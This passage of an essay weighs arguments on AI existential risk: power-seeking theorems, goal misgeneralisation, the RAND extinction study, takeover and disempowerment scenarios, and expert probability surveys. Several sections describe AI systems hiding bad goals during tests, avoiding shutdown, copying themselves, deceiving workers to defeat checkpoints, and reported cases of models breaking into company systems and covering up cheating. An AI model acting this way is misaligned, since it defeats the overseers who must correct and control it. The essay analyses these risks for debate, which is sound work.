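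His next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave and does nothing there but count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 end states and three remain outside it, the best state is in Dreamland in 97% of orderings, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go there. Either designers can remove the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

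Thorstad thinks the second answer is right, and it weakens the theorem as a prediction. The count depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the modeller merges A, B and C into a single state called "on", the share of orderings that favour staying on falls from three quarters to a half, even though the machine has not changed.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more orderings in which he does something terrible, without making him any more dangerous. Upbringing does not produce values at random, and neither does AI training. Turner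 and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

This objection rules out reading "three quarters" as the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. It also weakens an earlier assessment of the evidence. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found little empirical evidence of power-seeking but thought conceptual arguments and formal proofs justified a stronger expectation of it. The proofs now support that expectation less than they seemed to, so it depends more on the conceptual arguments.

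Those arguments can be made without counting goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) starts from a single goal that takes time to achieve. If people shut the system down before it finishes, it achieves less of that goal, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. This reasoning doesn't assume anything about how likely different goals are. The paper concedes, however, that an incentive of unknown strength isn't enough to predict what the system will do. A competing value might easily outweigh it, as Thorstad's values do when he leaves the bank alone.

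Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have an overwhelming incentive to take power. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it would want to survive even without a survival instinct, because its goals would probably go unachieved if it were destroyed. It would also want to push technology to its physical limits and claim the stars as resources. They expect an AI that resembled today's language models to end up with many preferences about its own internal workings, and it would need bigger computers to satisfy them as fully as possible. An AI with unlimited uses for matter and energy would have no obvious reason to leave any for people, and it would have a reason to stop them from interfering.

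This is the most direct answer to Thorstad's question about degree, because an agent with an unlimited goal never has enough power. But it assumes that at least one of the AI's preferences is unlimited and that nothing else the AI values, such as human welfare, outweighs that preference. Someone can worry about power-seeking and still doubt these assumptions. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists an essay by Carlsmith among the critiques of the book.

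### What goals training produces

Designers try to train good goals into AI systems, but this can go wrong in two well-known ways. One is reward mis-specification, in which designers reward the wrong thing. Researchers once rewarded a simple agent for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but learns a goal that leads to the wrong behaviour in other settings. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

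Thorstad accepts that errors like these will happen and that some will escape notice. But misalignment can be harmless, as it would be in a system that valued green tea slightly too much. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people would lose. He argues that no known case comes close to this, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why it would be silly to collect keys and ignore the chests, and he expects AI systems' mistakes to become rarer and smaller as the systems become more capable and train on more varied material.

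The evidence Hadshar reviewed does not fully fit that expectation. In one study of agents that were not language models and had mis-specified rewards, the more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. In early experiments on language models, larger models and those with more training on human feedback were more likely to produce statements expressing a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. Hadshar treats both findings as tentative, and a model that produces such statements may not act on them.

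Carlsmith's more basic reply is that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like sex and status, which usually served that end. People now understand what evolution selected them for, and they use contraception anyway. Similarly, an AI could know exactly what its designers wanted and still have learned to want something else. The comparison has limits, because AI developers are trying to produce particular motives and evolution was not. Carlsmith recognises that developers will train hard against any power-seeking they can see.

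An AI's behaviour can mislead its developers. In an experiment that Carlsmith describes, people gave feedback to an AI that was learning to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. People had rewarded it for how things looked, so it could mislead them without intending to. Ngo and Bales, whose argument Thorstad summarises, worry about a more capable system that has harmful goals and a reason to hide them. It would behave well whenever it expected a test, so developers would see reassuring results whether or not a system's goals were good.

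Thorstad's own test of a language model has this difficulty. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as "far from the best", to suppose it was a superintelligence with the same order. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it politely refused and gave moral reasons.

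The refusal is good evidence against an old fear, that an AI would follow a badly worded order to the letter because it didn't understand what people meant, but Carlsmith never relied on that fear. An AI with decent values would refuse, and so would one hiding bad values, so we can't tell from the refusal which kind GPT-4o is. A chat about an imaginary machine also doesn't test what a model does when it has tools and a task to finish.

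By 2026 developers were reporting that models with tools sometimes exceeded the limits people had set. The break-in at Hugging Face and the covered-up cheating that worried even the Breakthrough Journal writers are better evidence of how models behave than GPT-4o's answer. They give reason to doubt that a model will follow a rule just because it can explain it.

This evidence still only weakly supports the claim Carlsmith needs. When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, there was no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. A model that breaks into a company's computers during a test comes closer, since it gains access nobody meant it to have. But people also break rules and hide it without wanting to rule the world, and none of those reports shows a model trying to gain lasting control over humanity.

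## Whether AI could kill everyone

An AI system that had the goal of killing everyone would still need a way to do it. Marcus had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it might. In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published an attempt to find one, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the researcher Hiltzik drew on in his Los Angeles Times column, proposed the project and began it as a sceptic.

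### The RAND study

Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, three threats commonly regarded as existential. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

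They found no way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, the explosions couldn't reach everybody and there would be too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

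The team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

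The researchers argued that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. Deliberate geoengineering, or large-scale interference with the climate, might cause extinction. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". But they added that it was unclear what AI would contribute, and that anyone attempting it would have to hide a huge manufacturing effort from international monitoring.

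The hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two threats. The study only partly supports Hiltzik's headline claim that AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
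- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

He concludes that an AI would need all four to succeed, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps without meaning to. He also concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. These views are compatible because, although developers might give an AI the wrong objective by mistake, the AI would then have to pursue it deliberately and overcome great practical difficulties.

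Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI or from people. He also supports AI safety research, and thinks even people who doubt the extinction argument have reason to support it, because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

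### Why the last survivors matter

If a disaster killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A 2022 forecasting tournament counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
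|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

To leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. Something that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would still leave about 800,000 survivors, 160 times as many.

A disease's death toll also depends on how many people catch it. Suppose a disease kills 99.99% of those it infects but infects all but 1% of the world's population. About 80 million people survive because they never caught it, and only about 790,000 survive the infection. Making the disease even deadlier would hardly change the number of survivors. Survival therefore depends heavily on how dispersed people are and how much time they have to react. People on a remote island may hear about an epidemic weeks before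 it could reach them, and more frightening news gives them more reason to turn ships away.

The figure of 800,000 survivors can also be too reassuring. If they were spread evenly, a town of 10,000 people would have one survivor and a city of 10 million would have a thousand, who would have to find one another without working power or hospitals. A community that escapes together has much better prospects than the same number scattered across a continent. The RAND researchers also recognised that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction might come long after the first disaster. Someone who combined several methods would not need any one of them to be almost perfectly lethal.

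An AI that had to hunt down survivors would have to keep running after the collapse it had caused. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people on both sides, includes a sceptic who thinks it could not do so for long enough. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before machines can maintain themselves, so a system that destroyed civilisation would lose its electricity and spare parts, and some people would outlive it.

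This objection is a good one against plans that need follow-up attacks, as the RAND team thought a pandemic would. It is weaker against an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, or whose plan could finish without it. Its strength also depends on how long machines will need people. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But robots wear out too, and an AI would need factories, mines and power stations to replace them.

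### Whether people would have warning

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema in 2023, argues that people would have many chances to intervene because AI would depend on human industry. Blake Richards, who works on AI and neuroscience at McGill University, wrote it with Agüera y Arcas and two other colleagues. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. They also accept that it could in principle cause extinction, but think this extremely unlikely.

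One species wipes out another, they write, by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI doesn't compete with us for resources at present, because we supply its energy, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it depends on us, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, and try to preserve us. It could treat people as superfluous only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation, along with the supply chains that connect them. That would take a long time, and people could halt the process at every major step. An AI would also need access to weapons before it could kill large numbers of people, and a government building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be a clear warning.

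Richards and his co-authors call these points "checkpoints". Pinker makes the same argument more briefly, saying that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them philosophers, set the argument out as premises and test them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter that Marcus signed. They think checkpoints are of little use after someone has built a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it and hack into military networks. It would expect people to try to switch it off, so it might copy itself to many places or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

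Swoboda and his co-authors say that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, but an AI with money would still have to buy chips from the people who make them. In the examples they give, the AI depends on people and hides from them what they are contributing to. This concealment would be enough to defeat a checkpoint, since workers who don't know what a factory is for have no reason to close it. But the AI would have to deceive many people for a long time, and persuasion and concealment are among the abilities that Vermeer thinks it would most need. The Hugging Face break-in makes the hacking more plausible, but getting into one company's computers doesn't show that an AI could control a country's weapons.

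Swoboda and his co-authors see more promise in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. It works only if developers can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone agrees to stop. New models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and methods for examining how a model works can give plausible but misleading results. Competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. None of the leading AI companies joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and Swoboda and his co-authors doubt that the companies would act more responsibly when more was at stake.

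Companies' refusal to pause in 2023 is weak evidence of how they would respond to a clear threat, because many people at the time saw no such threat. It does show that a warning won't stop anyone unless people agree on what it means. Richards and his co-authors are most convincing about physical industry, which changes slowly and visibly, and less convincing about software, where a dangerous ability could appear between one model and the next.

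### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such dangers, answered Vermeer in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It mainly objects that RAND tested the wrong plan, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, after which the 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands surrendered. That is roughly one death for every 7,800 people, and at the same rate about a million deaths would subdue the whole world.

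Once an AI had lasting control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A comment below the article adds that it would have billions of years. This would remove nearly all the obstacles in RAND's scenarios. An AI already in charge wouldn't need to hide a factory from inspectors, because it would control the inspectors. It could build machines to maintain itself before it harmed anyone. Remote communities would gain little from isolating themselves if it could search for them for a century. The arithmetic of survivors shows how hard it is to kill everyone in one blow, but it is much less relevant to an AI that has control and no time limit.

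The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the most difficult part, which is how an AI would get the equivalent of an invading army. The bombing led to surrender because a large German army had already invaded and was ready to continue. German control was also temporary, since other countries went on fighting and the occupation ended after five years. Nobody has ever controlled the whole world, so there is no historical example of the Observatory's scenario. The Observatory admits that the scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

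One reader objected in the comments that the reply unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defense of the study, but Vermeer asks a broader question in his article's title. His team did not test a takeover followed by extinction, so their conclusions about three direct attacks can't settle whether AI could kill everyone. In other RAND work, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously, with potentially catastrophic results.

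A takeover would make extinction easier, but it might also remove one reason for it, because people who can no longer resist are not much of a threat. The Observatory says extinction could follow "if desired", so its argument still needs a reason why an AI in control would want extinction, or at least not care whether it happened. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one by claiming that a superintelligence would have unlimited uses for matter and energy.

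In that case, human extinction could be a side effect. Bostrom illustrated this with an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to use the material in their bodies for more paperclips, without valuing anyone's death for its own sake. The RAND team required an AI with the objective of extinction, so they did not test this possibility either. Their requirement makes sense for an AI that has to hide from people and chase the last survivors, but less sense for one that can already remake the planet as it likes. Richards and his co-authors mention a natural case of extinction as a side effect. Scientists believe that the spread of plants, which had no objective, changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian period and helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, though the other quarter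 survived.

### Permanent loss without extinction

An AI that took control might also leave people alive indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other disasters, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might still be healthy and even rich, but humanity would have lost any meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way of getting it back.

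Disempowerment could begin without a battle or other obvious disaster. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI because it decided better or more cheaply, until their institutions could no longer work without it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone isn't disempowerment. A government that lets an AI draft its budget has lost little if ministers can reject the draft and have officials who know how to write another. The loss becomes existential only when nobody can realistically reverse the arrangement.

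A researcher who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", an earlier work on this idea, thinks it could end in extinction as well. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, this researcher writes that people could lose power and die out quickly, after an AI went rogue, or gradually. The step from lost power to extinction needs its own argument here too, because people without influence can survive for a very long time.

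RAND's method cannot test disempowerment at all. The study counted survivors, and in this scenario all 8 billion people might survive.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a different distinction, based on how a disaster comes about. She calls a risk *decisive* if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over. People usually think of existential catastrophe this way. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, defines it as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total.

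An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that society could survive one at a time. AI might spread false information, help criminals attack computer networks, put people out of work and make mass surveillance easier. Each of these could weaken institutions or people's trust in them. Eventually a fairly modest shock might set off failures that spread from one weakened system to another and end in an irreversible collapse. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the economy might run well and no collapse need happen.

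The RAND team tested only decisive attacks, although their point about weakened survivors and the next catastrophe partly resembles Kasirzadeh's idea. If she is right, the two claims about AI are more closely connected than they look, because people who use AI for cyberattacks or propaganda would add to existential risk as well as doing immediate harm, even if no AI ever tried to take power.

That follows only if the damage accumulates faster than people repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that many important institutions could come to depend on the same AI models and so fail together. But institutions also learn from attacks, and a bank that has lost money to one fraud usually guards against the next. The claim that nobody could recover is the hardest to defend. Even after a worldwide collapse, millions or billions of people might survive, and they would have centuries to rebuild.

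## What the published probabilities of extinction are worth

The RAND researchers could not determine whether AI could kill everyone, but many people have estimated the probability that it will cause a disaster on that scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, according to Axios, and Elon Musk has said about 20%. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes his interview and eleven others with current and former AI company staff.

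Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed the interviews, admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Surveys of thousands of researchers rely less on a few outspoken people, but their results still depend on how the question is worded and who replies.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because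 a minority gave very high figures.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A small shift in answers was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. Across all three wordings of the question, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which took it past half and moved the median to 10%.

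A change of wording had the same effect in 2023. One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that people's *inability to control* AI would cause it, and their median was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause it and so can't be more likely than all of them together. But 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave an answer of at least 10%, a difference that chance could explain. A median of 10% therefore doesn't show much more concern than a median of 5%.

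None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says it is unclear how much of the probability researchers assign to literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) examines, is for everyone dying within a decade. The survey median is similar, but the main survey question includes disempowerment and has no deadline.

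Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's objection that some of the survey's questions assume people will eventually build machines that can do every task. The question about the long-run effects of such machines does assume this, but its mean probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%. The mean was higher for the general question, which doesn't make that assumption, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

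Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains that the survey's questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen. This criticism is harder to answer because only about a tenth of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Many were therefore probably estimating the result of a process they had never thought through.

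### Who replies

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023. In the next round it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a probability below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 5%.

That is an extreme case, and AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt anything close to it. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The group paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have joined to promote a cause.

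Self-selection can still have a large effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience answered almost the same question before the event began, with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The wording and format differed a little and more than two years had passed, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample.

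### Forecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, along with specialists in AI and other dangers. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The table compares their answers, as Grace and colleagues report them, with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

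| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
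| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. There were few AI experts, so their median has a wide 95% interval, from 0.49% to 10%, which slightly overlaps the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The general existential-risk experts' interval starts at 1.9%, so their disagreement with the superforecasters is clearer.

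It isn't clear whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled soon enough to be scored, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. Experts know more about the technology, but people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become experts on that danger. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists in other fields have a poor record as forecasters.

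The format of a question can matter more than who answers it. In another exercise, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. The reply is reasonable for researchers used to numbers. But if a few examples can change an answer that much, the people answering can't have had a settled probability in mind.

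Other surveys sound similar but cover much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. Its examples of catastrophic harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

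### What researchers worry about most

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, didn't ask for probabilities, which they think hide the diversity of researchers' views. In June and July 2024 they asked people who had published AI papers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

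The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an account by the researcher who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. The three together come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could count in several categories.

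This survey also had a low response rate. The team wrote to 99,516 authors and reports that 7.6% responded, while AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%. Both figures are defensible, because about 7.6% of those authors started the survey and about 4.3% ended up in the analysis.

The result is good evidence that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think extinction is improbable. Someone could put the chance at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Most respondents saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, yet 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

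### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith reached his estimate by giving each of his six premises a probability and multiplying them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
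| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In his report, Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, about a year after publishing it, he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The product is very sensitive to modest disagreements. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give less than 2%. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8%. A reader who accepts Thorstad's objections might think the power-seeking premise ten times less likely than Carlsmith does, and changing only that number lowers the result to about 0.5%.

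Splitting a claim into more steps can also artificially lower the probability calculated for it. Suppose someone gives each of six premises a 90% probability, which makes the probability of the whole claim 53%. If a critic then splits each premise in two and the person gives all twelve 90%, the result falls to 28%, although the claim is the same. To be consistent, the person would have to give each of the twelve about 95%, but people are often reluctant to sound that sure about the future.

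Another mistake is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. For example, a traveller's flight might be late on 20% of days, and she might miss her connection on 20% of days. If she misses it on 90% of the days when the flight is late, the chance that both happen is 20% × 90%, or 18%. Multiplying 20% by 20% would give only 4%. Similarly, anyone judging whether AI could disempower humanity has to imagine a world where AI systems have already sought power and done enormous damage. People who picture today's world instead may choose a number that is too low.

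Carlsmith was aware of these problems. He stated each premise as conditional on the earlier ones and added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps. Splitting the claim into premises also helps, because a vivid story about an AI takeover can seem likely until someone asks about each part. His total covers only one route to catastrophe, so the overall risk from AI would be higher if there are others.

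### Whether the numbers are prophecies

Ten percent comes up surprisingly often. It was the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, and Hubinger and Carlsmith both now say more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% in the SMARTmania article, and calls that absurdly high. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. But the people were estimating different events with different deadlines, so their similar numbers don't show that they agree. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which may include these very estimates. Ten percent is also a natural choice for anyone who thinks something is unlikely but too serious to dismiss.

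Vermeer calls such forecasts untestable prophecies. Khlaaf similarly says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they don't resemble religious arguments. Axios reports that even Hinton, who has given a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

They are right that nobody can check these numbers in the usual way. If a weather forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, but humanity can go extinct only once. Waiting hardly helps either. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.4% are equally likely to be the right figure for the next decade. If humanity is still here in 2036, their confidence in the sceptic's figure should rise only from 50% to about 53%, because survival was likely under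 both figures.

The same objection applies to low estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38% also rests on judgments about events that have never happened, though its two decimal places make it look more scientific.

Parts of the argument are easier to test than the overall probability of extinction. People can see whether companies deploy systems that plan and act for themselves, and whether such systems seek power and do damage on the scale Carlsmith describes. Forecasters can also make predictions about nearer events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts put the chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies slide into authoritarianism by 2040 at about 25% if AI progress is rapid. Accuracy on such questions would be some reason to trust forecasters, but far from proof that they are right about extinction.

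### What the forecasting record shows

Many recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The error is clearer in mathematics. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to produce publishable theorems about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which meant the 2040s at the earliest. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

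The errors didn't all go in one direction. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their dates later for 15. Wording also affects the dates. In 2023, researchers gave even odds of automating every *occupation* by 2116, nearly 70 years later than for every *task*, although the two are almost the same. Experts can disagree widely even when the question is precise. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2025 survey asked experts for the chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

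Forecasters who underestimated AI progress have reason to raise some of their probabilities for events with deadlines. Carlsmith gives 65% to his first premise, that powerful planning systems will become possible by 2070. If that figure were 95% and his others stayed the same, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%. The increase is limited because a forecaster who was wrong about theorems has learned little about whether an AI would seek power or whether people could stop it. Faster progress might also leave less time for safety work, but how much that matters is a separate judgment.

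### Acting on a guess

AI Impacts accepts that its figures are rough but argues that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or restrict AI is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, even if it never writes down a probability. Carlsmith similarly thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", since their actions express bets about the future anyway. Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't make it zero, though a decision often needs only a range of probabilities rather than a single number.

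Even a low estimate can justify considerable effort. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million deaths on average, before counting future generations. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives on average if the risk were 0.38%, and about 80 million if it were 10%. Either figure would justify an inexpensive measure that worked. A long halt to AI development would be expensive and would delay medicines and other benefits, so whether it is justified could depend on which estimate is right.

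This reasoning can be abused, because almost any invented danger seems to deserve attention if it would supposedly kill everyone on Earth. There has to be some evidence that the danger is real and that the proposed measure would reduce it, and a survey of guesses can't provide much of either. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that there is no consensus for outsiders to follow. One commenter replied that 2% and 17% would call for much the same response, trying to make extinction far less likely. Another pointed out that some forecasters may give low figures because they expect governments to restrict AI. Using those figures to argue against restrictions would then undermine one of the reasons they are low.

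## Whether the AI field exaggerates the danger

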